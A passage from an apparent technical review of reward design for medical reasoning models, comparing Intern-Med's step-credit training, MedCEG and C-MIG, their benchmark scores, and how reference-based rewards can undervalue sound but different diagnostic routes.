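| Intern-S2-Preview | 56.4 | 71.3% |
| Intern-Med | 62.4 | 84.1% |
| gemma-4-31B | Not given | 73.6% |

The gains of 6.0 and 12.8 points are large but uneven. Intern-Med leads gemma-4-31B, the best outside model in the comparison, by 21.5 points on the Medbullets exam questions and by only 0.9 on MedXpertQA, the hardest set.

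These figures reflect the whole training process, and MedState-GPO was one part of it. The team first trained the base model on a large corpus, much of it private, and on step-by-step reasoning written by a stronger model. From that checkpoint it trained three specialists, for knowledge, reasoning and safety, and used MedState-GPO only for the reasoning specialist. A new copy of the checkpoint then learned from all three specialists (distillation), and a last stage restored its general abilities. The report gives no scores for the checkpoint or the specialists, so the results support the process as a whole but don't show how much of the 12.8 points came from new data, distillation or step credit.

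The team could have isolated the effect of the step credit by training a second reasoning specialist on the same questions and changing only $\alpha$ to 0, which turns MedState-GPO into ordinary GRPO. The report doesn't give the value of $\alpha$, name the judge model or identify who wrote the checklists, so it would be hard for anyone else to run this test.

As indirect evidence, Yang and colleagues grouped answers by the length of the trace relative to each model's average. For traces more than 2.5 times as long as average, Intern-Med was right 59% of the time and the base model 18%. Near the average length, both were right about 69% of the time. Yang and colleagues consider this consistent with training that favours productive steps, but it is equally consistent with the earlier training on neatly organised reasoning, since the base model had neither kind of training.

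MedBench comes from the same laboratory as Intern-Med, and five people worked on both projects. The Intern-Med team removed MedBench questions from its training data, but people who know a benchmark's tasks well can still prepare for them. *MedBench v5* (Ding, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also describes an audit of the reasoning process that would be more directly relevant to step credit. The audit withholds test results, delays them or inserts a contradiction, then checks whether the model identifies the gap, requests what is missing and revises its diagnosis. It also tracks whether an invented finding still appears in the final diagnosis. Intern-Med's report gives only the overall MedBench score.

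### A sound route that differs from the reference

One clinician might diagnose the thyroid patient by considering and rejecting anaemia, depression and heart disease in turn, while another might recognise the whole pattern at once. Both could be right, but scoring against a reference that describes only one route may undervalue the other.

MedCEG is the most exposed to this problem because its graph comes from a single explanation by Gemini. In the thyroid example, the trace that went straight to the diagnosis had a reasoning score of 0.42, which gives it a total reward of 0.83, against 1.00 for a complete match. GRPO can magnify this small gap because it divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. If three traces earn 1.00 and one earns 0.83, the advantages are +0.58 for each of the three and −1.73 for the fourth. Training would strongly discourage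 a correct answer because it took a different route. When some answers in the group are wrong, the standard deviation is larger and the effect is much weaker.

C-MIG has no reference route, so it can credit any evidence that points to the right disease. However, it is biased towards early commitment. A summary that keeps anaemia and depression as possibilities until the blood tests are back will usually raise the probability of "hypothyroidism" less than one that names it immediately, even though the cautious summary may be better medicine. Miao and colleagues also criticise exact matching because it gives "allergic sinusitis" no credit when the correct answer is "allergic rhinitis", but their own reward for the final diagnosis also requires an exact match.

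When the answer is right, Intern-Med is more lenient toward traces that depart from its checklist. A correct trace that establishes nothing on the checklist gets equal weights and an advantage of +1 for every step, the same average as one that follows the checklist exactly. In a failed trace, a sound step gets a smaller penalty if it isn't on the checklist.

Reference graphs and checklists could include several accepted routes, with each trace scored against the one it fits best. When Mu and colleagues replaced the critical graph with the full evidence graph, performance collapsed, but the full graph added detail to the same explanation, so the policy had more to cover and no alternative way to succeed. None of the three teams measured how often sound reasoning scores poorly against its reference. Physicians could test this by writing two or three sound solutions to the same case and comparing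 the credit each receives.
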